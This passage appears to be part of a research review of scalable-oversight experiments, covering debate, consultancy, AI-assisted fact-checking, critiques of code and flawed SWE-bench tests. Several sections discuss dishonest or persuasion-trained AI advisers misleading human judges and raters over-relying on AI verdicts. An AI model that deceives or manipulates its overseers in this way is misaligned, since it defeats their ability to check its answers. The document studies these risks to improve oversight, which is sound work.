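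Comparing debate with consultancy measures how well debate protects judges from an adviser who may be lying. A judge who always believes such an adviser scores 50%, and dishonest human advisers fooled judges 40% of the time. In debate, an opponent who has read the same story can expose the lie. Debate showed no advantage with GPT-4 in 2023 because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges answered correctly 87% of the time when it argued for a wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Consultancy with GPT-4 was therefore already fairly safe, and an opponent had little to add.

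In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues found more evidence that the adviser's skill matters. Selecting for more persuasive arguments made a lone adviser more misleading, which lowered the judges' accuracy. When both sides of a debate became more persuasive, accuracy rose, because the advantage of arguing for the truth grew.

Both studies with positive results depended on quotations that software had verified. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right. A labeller comparing two legal arguments might be able to verify a quotation from a statute but still not know whether the statute applies.

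The answer key was also imperfect. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters whether they agreed with the official answer. The debaters considered about 10% of the official answers debatable and another 3% wrong or probably wrong, from which the researchers estimated a ceiling on accuracy of about 92.5%. The researchers told judges to choose the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, so some questions tested how well judges could guess what the author had in mind.

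### Whether help beats deference

Studies of hidden-passage debates leave out the most obvious comparison, in which a person asks the model for its answer and accepts it. When Khan and colleagues gave an AI judge the full story, it answered 92.5% of questions correctly. A person who copied that model's answers might well have beaten the 88% accuracy that people reached by judging debates, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of questions.

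Recchia and colleagues argue that tests of oversight methods should include simple deference as a baseline. The corresponding condition is open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it considers correct and the person knows that it is usually right. The person can match the model's accuracy with no effort by accepting every answer. Consultancy with an adviser who is wrong half the time is a much easier baseline to beat.

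Deference also becomes harder to beat as models improve. Suppose there are two options, the model is right with probability *m*, and people reject a share *u* of its wrong answers and a share *v* of its right ones. Their accuracy is

*m*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *m*)*u*,

which exceeds *m* only if *u*/*v* is greater than *m*/(1 − *m*). When the model is right 75% of the time, people have to be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. When it is right 95% of the time, they have to be more than 19 times as likely. The experts in *EduPanel* rejected 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct ratings. On a two-option task, those rates would beat deference only if the assistant was right less than about 81% of the time.

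In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult two-option questions while chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people using it were right 69%. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both options reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

The main experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants first estimated the probability that each option was correct. They then read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of online research without using other AI systems, they gave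 a final estimate. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them research whether its answer was correct.

The guidance did not help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Based on the reported spread of scores, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +1 percentage points, so a large benefit is very unlikely. The other two measures specified in advance, both based on the probabilities participants gave, also showed no significant difference. The guidance made results significantly worse among the first 67 participants, but not among the remaining 39.

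GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants could have matched or slightly exceeded their own scores by copying every GPT-4 answer, without doing around 16 hours of research.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong. It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident when a search finds no evidence against an answer, but average confidence in wrong answers should still fall. If a search finds contrary evidence for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, someone who starts 75% confident should go up to 80% after finding none and down to 33% after finding some. Their average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to 66%.

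Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants' explanations fit this, since several took the absence of contradiction as proof that GPT-4 was right. The questions were also very hard for laypeople, and one participant said they sided with the AI because the legal material was too difficult to follow. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of not understanding the evidence. A third group that did its research before seeing the answer would have helped to separate the two.

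The guidance was not very good either. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Better guidance might have worked, and the researchers stress that their results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

Requiring every method to be more accurate than deferring to the model may be too strict. Debate, for example, is meant to protect people from a model that can't be trusted, and that protection may be worth having even if it reduces accuracy when the model is honest. But this reasoning doesn't justify using assistance to improve ordinary labels if assisted labellers are less accurate than the assistant and aren't protected when it misleads them. An experiment can test for both benefits by comparing the accuracy of assisted people with that of the model's usual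 answers, then measuring how often people resist when the model argues for a wrong answer.

### Questions without a list of options

A computer can easily score multiple-choice questions, but few real requests come with a list of possible answers. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) adapted sandwiching to an open-ended task, writing the requirements for a website. Someone who wants a recipe-sharing site may not know which decisions a developer needs from them or be able to tell whether a finished specification is good.

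Their system divides the specification into small topics and asks the user about one at a time. Users choose or rank options and can also answer that they don't know or don't care. The system uses these answers to revise its remaining questions, and a model then writes the full document. To score this document, the researchers broke a target document based on a real website into individual requirements and measured what share of them the new document met.

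| Model that wrote the document | Company's coding tool, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Small structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The improvement over the coding tools ranged from 2 points with Claude to 19 with GPT-5. The 54% gain that Zhou and colleagues emphasise for Gemini is relative to ordinary conversation, which did much worse than Gemini's coding tool. Human judges also rated websites built from the structured documents as closer to the target than those built without questions.

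Very few people took part in this version of the sandwiching experiment. In the main tests, one AI model read the target document and played the user, and another did the scoring. The researchers checked both against human data, but a simulated user that can consult a complete specification may answer more consistently than a person with a vague idea of what they want. The score also favours longer documents, because it counts the target requirements that a document meets but doesn't penalise unwanted additions.

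This method also differs from Bowman and colleagues' in who has the missing information. Their participants tried to extract facts that the model had and they lacked. Here the missing information is what the user wants, and the method succeeds by getting that into the document. This is useful for discovering what a labeller wants from an answer, but it doesn't show that the labeller can spot an error in one.

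### From answered questions to preference labels

A gain in a sandwiching experiment shows that people can get knowledge from an assistant when a right answer exists and experts know it. This is good evidence that help could improve labels on similar questions. How far the result extends to other questions depends on whether people can still detect the assistant's errors, which the multiple-choice format and the assistant's honesty made easier.

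When a question has two options and one right answer, ruling out one option settles it, but both answers in a preference pair may be flawed. A list of options also makes the assistant easier to question. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants asked the model whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that earlier replies wouldn't influence the next. They took inconsistent replies as a sign that the model was unsure. An open question has too many possible answers to check this way. Participants also found the model less reliable on questions of interpretation, where it was more likely to invent things, and open-ended requests often involve interpretation. Multiple-choice questions are common online, so the model had probably been trained more on them than on the unfamiliar tasks for which oversight matters most.

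Because the mistakes made by the model in Bowman and colleagues' study were accidental, asking again often exposed them. A model optimized to persuade could give consistent answers and leave out evidence against them. In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, judges chose the wrong answer 13% of the time when GPT-4 argued for it and 40% of the time when a skilled person did. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the errors in human consultancies to judges failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Training on human approval could unintentionally teach an assistant to persuade people of wrong answers, because it rewards convincing arguments whether or not they are true.

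To come closer to real labelling, an experimenter could have a model write two full answers to each question in a set with a withheld key, then ask non-experts which answer is better. On most pairs, the assistant would give its honest opinion. On a few random pairs, which the labellers couldn't identify, it would argue as strongly as it could for the worse answer. The results would show whether assisted labellers are more accurate than both unaided labellers and the assistant's own choices, and how much of that accuracy remains when the assistant argues for the worse answer. The results would still apply only to questions that experts can answer.

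## Fact-checking experiments on real chatbot answers

Most sandwiching experiments use exam questions or reading tests. In a Google DeepMind study, Jain and colleagues instead used answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. They split the answers into sentences and asked people whether a given sentence was factually accurate. Raters also saw the user's request and the whole answer, since a sentence such as "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" is unclear without the one before it. The test set contained 1,918 sentences.

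### Where the gold labels came from

Three people from a pool trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became its gold label. The researchers dropped any sentence that at least one rater marked as needing no check. They reviewed some of the labels and found them very accurate, but they don't report how many they reviewed, how often the three raters agreed, how long the raters took or what tools they used. The error rate of the gold labels is therefore unknown. If each rater was right 90% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time. If each was right only 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time, and the gold labels would contain at least as many errors as the best methods in the study appeared to make.

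The AI fact-checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. The people who wrote its training examples and the trained raters who made the gold labels came from different pools, so the AI did not learn directly from those raters. But if the raters also searched the web, a false claim repeated on many websites could mislead both them and the AI, and following the AI's wrong verdict would then count as correct.

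The gold labels may also contain the same errors that the crowdworkers in the experiment made. The trained raters had to call some sentences accurate or inaccurate even though they were hard to confirm or refute. If most people lean the same way on such sentences, the gold labels make people look better than the AI.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining outputs that gave this verdict. They then routed by confidence, using the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 62% and the majority vote of unassisted crowdworkers otherwise.

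| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | 280 on which the AI was unsure | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82% |
| Routing | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92% |

The last column follows from the other two. (An appendix gives 84.7% instead of 80.6% for the people's majority vote, without explaining the difference, but that is still below the AI.)

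If *s* is the share of sentences that go to people, and *h* and *a* are the accuracies of people and the AI on those sentences, routing improves on the AI alone by

*s*(*h* − *a*) = (280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points.

People were much less accurate than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell less on the sentences where the AI had low confidence. Compared with the high-confidence sentences, the AI's accuracy was 32 points lower and people's was 11 points lower. Routing therefore achieved complementarity without showing anyone the AI's output.

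The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the benefit, which tends to overstate the benefit. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the finding doesn't depend on that exact threshold, but the researchers didn't test the method on new sentences.

The benefit also depends on a small number of gold labels. People were right on about 30 more of the 280 sentences than the AI was. Correcting a gold label that wrongly favoured people would narrow that lead by two, so about 15 such errors could account for all of it. The trained raters probably found these sentences harder than average too. Experts would need to recheck only these 280 labels, because routing uses the AI's verdict on all the others.

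### What the raters saw

Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences it was unsure about. They ran ten experiments with different raters, one without help and nine with different parts of the AI's output. In the debate version, raters saw two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. The results below are for individual raters on the 280 sentences. "Higher" and "lower" mean significantly different, in the statistical sense, from raters without help.

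| What raters saw | All 280 | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3%, higher | 79.3%, higher | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict (two versions, with and without confidence) | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
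| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84%, higher | Lower |
| Debate | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

When the AI was right, raters who saw its quotations, reasoning and verdict were about 15 points more accurate than unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they were right only about 45% of the time, roughly 16 points worse than without help, judging by the other figures. These effects nearly cancelled out. Raters over-relied on the assistant even though they had been told in the instructions that it made mistakes and warned above its output that it could be misleading.

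Quotations were safer, perhaps because a rater who sees only the quotations may still read them correctly when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. Seeing the verdict too gives the rater a reason to read them the AI's way. This also complicates the measure of over-reliance, which counts the AI as wrong whenever its verdict is wrong, even if the evidence it found was good.

Debate and plain search results neither clearly helped nor clearly misled raters, so raters may have largely ignored them. The debate was a weak version of the method because the model had not been trained to argue both sides, and raters had to read twice as much text as with the next longest form of help.

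The evidence that quotations improved overall accuracy is also fairly weak. The *p*-value was 0.023, but this was one of nine comparisons with unassisted raters. If no form of help had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a result that strong about 19% of the time. Quotations did significantly better than debate and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other six forms of help. The evidence for over-reliance is stronger, because the drops with reasoning and a verdict were much too large to be explained by the number of tests.

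None of the help saved time. Raters took longer with every form than without any, and longest with search results alone.

### Practice and pay

The researchers then repeated the quotation experiment to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority on 84.5%. Sending the doubtful sentences to this group raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted people judged them.

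Those two points can't all be attributed to the quotations. The 89.3% came from the first wave, when the raters were new to the study. The repeat was open to people who had taken part before, and it collected an average of 6.4 ratings per sentence instead of 5.3, which makes a majority vote more accurate.

A final wave added a new unassisted group recruited under the same conditions, which made the comparison fairer. Unassisted individuals were right on 74.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% in the earlier comparison. With majority votes, routing reached 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with quotations, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,918. Showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%, a statistically significant drop.

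Practice probably helped, including practice on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But participants could join several experiments that used the same sentences, so some may have remembered a sentence or the evidence the assistant had shown them for it. Those memories would have given the unassisted group some help.

Professional labellers do the same kind of work for months, so they probably resemble the raters in the final wave more than the newcomers. A developer who measured the benefit of quotations on new recruits could pay for an assistant that stops being useful within weeks. Jain and colleagues warn that results from one group of raters may not apply to another, or even to the same raters later.

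They also tested whether better pay would make raters more careful. Raters with at least six scored ratings earned double pay if they got 80% or more right. Unassisted raters were only slightly more accurate overall with the bonus (68.9%) than without it (67.3%), although they did better on the sentences the AI got wrong. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much, even with the bonus. When both groups could earn the bonus, raters who saw quotations scored 72.4%, no longer significantly better than the 68.9% of unassisted raters.

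### How to count "can't confidently assess"

Raters could choose from more labels than the gold standard used. They could mark a sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, say that it needed no check, or say that they couldn't confidently assess it. For scoring, the researchers counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate and "can't confidently assess" as an error. The paper gives two different rules for "needs no check". According to the main text, this answer counted as inaccurate, so it would be correct for a false sentence, but according to an appendix it was always an error.

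Merging the options can give raters credit for answers they don't know to be right. A rater who searches briefly, finds no source and answers "unsupported" is marked right if the sentence is false and wrong if it is true. A helpful quotation can correct the wrong answers by confirming that those sentences are true. That is a real improvement, but it doesn't make raters better at catching false sentences, which is what a developer most wants from a fact-checker. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false sentences would show whether raters also got better at catching false ones.

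Counting abstentions as errors creates a larger problem. Suppose unassisted raters abstain on 10% of sentences and are right on 75% of the rest. Their score is 0.90 × 75% = 67.5%. If help reduces abstention to 2% and raters are still right on 75% of the sentences they judge, the score rises to 0.98 × 75% = 73.5%. That six-point gain is as large as the one Jain and colleagues measured for quotations, even though the raters' verdicts are no more reliable. Even if raters only tossed a coin on the sentences they would otherwise have skipped, their score would rise by half a point for every percentage point drop in abstention.

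This may not have happened in the study, because the instructions asked raters to avoid abstaining. To rule it out, an experimenter can report, for each condition, how often raters abstained and how often they were right when they didn't. Accuracy alone isn't enough, since raters who abstain on every hard sentence will look very accurate. The same applies to preference labelling if labellers may call two answers equally good.

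### Evidence or explanation

An earlier experiment also found that explanations mislead people more than evidence does. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers check claims that other people had based on Wikipedia articles and written to fool fact-checkers. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, under one of five conditions: no help, ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, explanations for both sides, or the passages with the single explanation.

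| Help | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages and 74% with an explanation. They took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But ChatGPT's own verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so people who read its explanations did slightly worse than if they had copied every answer. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both sides did about as well as those who read the passages, but they lost much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right.

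Whether evidence or explanation gives higher accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If an explanation gains *G* points over evidence where the AI is right and loses *L* points where it is wrong, explanations are better overall only when the AI's accuracy is above *L*/(*L* + *G*). In Si and colleagues' experiment, *G* is 8 and *L* is 19, so the break-even accuracy is about 70%. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, it is about 74% when quotations alone are compared with quotations plus reasoning and a verdict. ChatGPT's accuracy was just above this, and the two kinds of help did equally well. Gemini was right on only 60.5% of the doubtful sentences, and quotations alone did better there.

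The calculation assumes that people would respond the same way to easier or harder items, but it fits another finding by Jain and colleagues. On sentences where the AI was more confident, some fuller forms of help did better than quotations. The AI alone did better still, so a developer could just use its verdicts for those sentences.

Two experiments from 2026 are related to the DeepMind study, though neither repeats it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about conservation. They made about 30% of the answers wrong, using plausible errors written by a model. Participants saw the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a model's explanation. People shown the paragraphs were about as accurate as those shown the full article, and faster. People shown explanations were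 also fast, but they caught fewer of the errors.

This experiment was a harsher test of explanations than the DeepMind one. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify whichever answer it received, so it usually argued for the wrong answers, though it sometimes objected to them. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini had tried to reach the right verdict. Ground truth was also easier to establish here, because an answer only had to match the article, whether or not the article was true.

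*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict these results. Its 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on a claim and its confidence, and could open the evidence with one click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. These explanations did not increase over-reliance, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the experiment. But the participants without an explanation still saw the verdict and confidence, a combination that had lowered accuracy in the DeepMind study when the AI was wrong. The comparison therefore measures only the effect of adding an explanation to the verdict and confidence. Easy access to the evidence may also have limited over-reliance.

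The task was different too. Participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, so they never had to say if the claim was true. Warren and colleagues had asked for a true-or-false judgement in a small pilot, but people often read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them consider its output. That was sensible for measuring reliance, but someone who wants accurate labels might prefer people to focus on the evidence, as they often did in the pilot.

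### From a true sentence to a better answer

Jain and colleagues tested single sentences because trustworthy gold labels were easier to get for them than for whole answers. A preference label requires judging two whole answers. If each answer has ten sentences, and a rater judges each sentence correctly 91.3% of the time with independent errors, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is only 16%. Many of the mistakes won't change which answer the rater judges better, but some will, and we can't work out how many from accuracy on single sentences.

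Even correct verdicts on every sentence leave much of the choice between answers to the labeller, who still has to decide how much each mistake matters, as with a list of flaws. An answer about a medicine might also contain no false sentences but omit a dangerous interaction with another drug, which checking its sentences would not reveal. The test set also excludes sentences that a trained rater thought needed no check, though a user may care a lot about an answer's tone or whether it gets to the point.

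Some of these choices have no factual answer. In an online discussion of the study, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even if it is hard to get from them. A commenter objected that people give different answers in different contexts and sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgements, so making them "more accurate" may not be a well-defined aim. The researchers agreed that quick preference judgements can be unreliable and suggested deliberation among people from different backgrounds. The study's gold labels can show whether help improved raters' knowledge of the facts, but if two labellers agree on every fact and still prefer different answers, fact-checking can't determine which of them is right.

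## Tasks that a program can check

Some tasks leave little room for disagreement about which answer is better. For example, software can check whether a program finds the shortest route through a network. In such verifiable domains, an experimenter can tell which answer is right without a record of a planted flaw or a panel of experts.

### Pairs of passing and failing solutions

To test preference labels this way, an experimenter takes programming problems with hidden tests, has a model write many solutions to each, and runs the tests. The experimenter then pairs a solution that passes with one that fails and asks labellers which is correct. Some labellers see critiques and others don't.

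The bugs occur naturally, and a pair can enter the set without anyone noticing its bug, so the set can include bugs that every reviewer would miss. Labellers also choose between two answers. McAleese and colleagues mostly measured how many bugs critics caught, but they describe this design as a direct measure of labellers' performance.

The CriticGPT paper describes one such experiment in an appendix. The problems resembled those in Code Contests, DeepMind's collection of competition problems. ChatGPT rarely solved the hard ones, so the researchers sampled many solutions to find some that passed. They then paired a correct solution with an incorrect one and had a critic write one critique of each. Contractors saw both critiques and had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution, without running any code.

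Contractors who saw the critiques did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. There was room for improvement, because contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation compared with the search for solutions. A model might need 200 attempts on average to find a correct solution, but the critic gets only one attempt to explain what is wrong with an incorrect one. Easier problems would have needed fewer attempts, but contractors could have judged the pairs of solutions to those problems without help unless they had very little time. The researchers did not test giving the critic much more computation.

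Critiquing both solutions also means that a false alarm can count against the correct one. Let *h* be the chance that the critic reports a serious bug in the failing solution, and *f* the chance that it reports one in the passing solution. Suppose labellers choose the solution without a reported bug, and guess if the critic reports a bug in both or neither. Their accuracy is

*h*(1 − *f*) + [*hf* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)]/2 = (1 + *h* − *f*)/2.

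A critic that reports bugs in 90% of failing solutions and 80% of passing ones would give these labellers an accuracy of 55%. A critic that reports bugs far less often, in 30% of failing solutions and 5% of passing ones, would give them 62.5%.

The trial used an early critic about the size of GPT-4, without the search procedure that later helped CriticGPT write more thorough critiques, so it provides little evidence about what a current critic could do. A statistically insignificant result may also mean that an experiment was too small. With 200 judgements in each condition and accuracy near 60%, an experiment would detect a real five-percentage-point gain only about one time in six. McAleese and colleagues expect the design to become more useful as models improve.

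### Critiques that a program can check

Hidden tests can score a labeller's choice, but they can't show whether a critique gave the right reason for it. Saunders and colleagues created four tasks in which a program can check the critique as well as the answer.

| Task | What the model has to do | What a valid critique identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
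| Logic | Set each variable in a formula to true or false so that every clause holds | A clause that doesn't hold |
| Sorting | Put a list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order |
| Reading | Answer multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer to it |

If a model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, a valid critique would point out that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The researchers chose tasks for which checking a critique is easier than doing the task. In the logic task, finding values that satisfy every clause may take a long search, but anyone can quickly confirm that a given clause fails. The reading task departs less from earlier designs, since its program relies on an answer key that people wrote.

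These checking programs, or oracles, also supplied the training data. Each model first learned from 100,000 examples of the tasks. It then learned from 50,000 critiques and another 100,000 examples of judging whether an answer was wrong. When the task was summarization, larger models had been better at critiquing their own answers. The results on these four tasks were broadly similar but less clear, and the researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental.

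No people judged answers in these tests, so the tests measure the quality of the critic and not the benefit to labellers. The same oracles could be useful in an experiment with people, because they can identify false critiques automatically, which a record of planted flaws can't. An experimenter could then count how often labellers believe a false critique and how often this leads them to the wrong answer. The tasks would have to be too long for people to do unaided in the time available.

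### Help with repairing programs

Another form of help did improve people's work on competition problems. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 30 Python programmers to repair model-written programs that failed at least one test. Eleven of the programmers were experts, including six medallists from national or international programming olympiads.

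The help was a version of the same program split into small functions, each with a description of what it was supposed to do. The researchers' software checked that this version produced the same outputs as the original, because splitting the program was not meant to fix it.

To find out which ways of splitting a program were useful, the researchers had people repair differently split versions. They measured the "assistive value" of each version as

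η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(*t*) d*t*,

where eval(*t*) is the share of tests that the program passes after someone has worked on it for time *t*. The value is higher when people fix more of the program and when they fix it sooner. The researchers then gave GPT-4 five pairs of better and worse versions, with programmers' comments on them, as examples to follow.

| | Fully repaired without help | Fully repaired with help |
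|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The test set had 30 problems, so each gain amounts to ten more repaired programs. If we treat the two conditions as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 10 to 57 points for non-experts and from 13 to 54 for experts. The benefit is therefore well established, but its size is uncertain. Non-experts with help did about as well as experts without it. They also took 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach an average of 68% of tests passed. Help made very little difference on easy problems.

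Several differences might explain why this help worked when OpenAI's critiques didn't. Unassisted programmers spent more than an hour on the programs, rather than 20 minutes, and they had example tests. They also knew they had a program to fix, whereas OpenAI's contractors had to decide which of two programs was broken. Splitting up a program also doesn't involve any claim about where the bug is, so it can't mislead anyone into thinking that sound code is faulty.

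Wen and colleagues didn't test whether split programs help people choose between two programs, which is a different task from repairing one. They did test whether split programs help an AI judge a program's correctness. GPT-4's accuracy at judging its own programs rose from 26.7% to 62.5% on one set of problems and from 10.2% to 42.9% on another, where random guessing would be expected to get 50%.

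The study also gives a reason not to rely on labellers' opinions about which help is best. When people compared two split versions without repairing them, they picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 picked it 78.1% of the time after seeing examples.

### AI judges that can run code

Developers also collect preference labels from AI models, and these AI judges can use software to check an answer. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) gave AI judges three tools, for searching the web, running code and checking mathematics. A model first decides which tools suit the two answers. It then runs those tools on each answer and uses the results to choose the better one. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge makes the choice.

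The table shows the results for an ordinary judge with detailed instructions, with and without the tools.

| Pairs | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 difficult programming problems | A solution from the original dataset | A GPT-4 solution that failed | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers | An answer by a model | An answer by the same model with errors added by the researchers | 78% | 80% |
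| 116 mathematics problems that GPT-4o got wrong | The dataset's answer | GPT-4o's answer | Higher than with tools | About 56% |

Tools made a much larger difference for a judge with a very short prompt, raising its accuracy on factual answers from 63% to 81%. Better instructions alone had raised the same model's accuracy to 78%, so much of that gain didn't require tools. On a different set of mathematics problems, tools did improve accuracy over detailed instructions alone.

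The programming result, which looks the most impressive, came from flawed pairs in which GPT-4 wrote every incorrect solution. Every judge without tools scored between 26% and 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because the judges, which were also GPT models, preferred GPT-4's style. Running the code may have helped partly by overriding that preference. A labeller could also have scored 100% by learning to recognise GPT-4's style and always choosing the other solution. To avoid this, an experimenter should take both solutions from the same model, as McAleese and colleagues did.

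Findeis and colleagues also had three non-experts judge the factual answers. Excluding ties, which made up 18% of their judgements, the non-experts agreed with the reference 76.8% of the time, less often than the best AI judges with tools. The non-experts didn't have the tools' results, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tools would have helped them.

On ordinary chat and safety questions, which the tools were not designed for, accuracy fell by less than 2%. The drop was small partly because the system left 73.9% of those choices to the ordinary judge. On simple programming problems, however, the tools reduced accuracy by up to 9%. Ordinary judges built on GPT-4 already scored above 97% on these problems, so the tools had few mistakes to correct and many chances to introduce new ones.

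The researchers also examined 30 wrong choices. In nine, the system used an unsuitable tool, such as a fact-checker when the better answer was a refusal to help with something unsafe. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

### Tests that give the wrong verdict

A program's check is only as reliable as the tests people wrote for it. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 problems taken from issues reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the issue and the project's code, then writes a change, called a patch. Software then runs tests to check whether the patch fixes the issue without breaking anything else. Three software engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

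OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem never mentioned. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails immediately.
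- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the problem didn't ask for. One problem describes a single missing solution to an equation, but its tests cover two other issues that the original programmer fixed at the same time.
- The other 5.1% had various flaws.

OpenAI's summary attributes the whole 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, although its detailed account also includes faulty problem descriptions. In a labelling experiment, either flaw can cause a labeller to be marked wrong for choosing a failing solution that is just as good as the passing one.

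The audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so we can't apply the 59.4% to the whole set. The 82 flawed problems are 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the rest. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs AI benchmarks, had estimated 5% to 10%. Flawed problems are probably most common among those that models fail, and an experimenter looking for difficult pairs would choose those.

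OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the whole set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own judgement before they saw the AI analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the set. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who audited every task, puts the figure at 15% to 24%, but counts only unsolvable tasks.

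OpenAI's second audit also found tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the whole set, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

Whether strict or lenient tests do more damage depends on how often the model solves the problem. Suppose a share *p* of its solutions are correct, and the tests accept a share *a* of wrong solutions and reject a share *r* of correct ones. The share of passing solutions that are correct is

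*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

The table assumes that the tests accept 1% of wrong solutions and reject 10% of correct ones.

| Share of the model's solutions that are correct | Passing solutions that are correct | Failing solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 52% |

When a model almost never solves a problem, even slightly lenient tests let through as many wrong solutions as correct ones. McAleese and colleagues searched through many attempts at hard problems, so their design depended heavily on thorough tests. If both solutions in a pair are wrong, even a perfect critic can't help labellers find a correct one.

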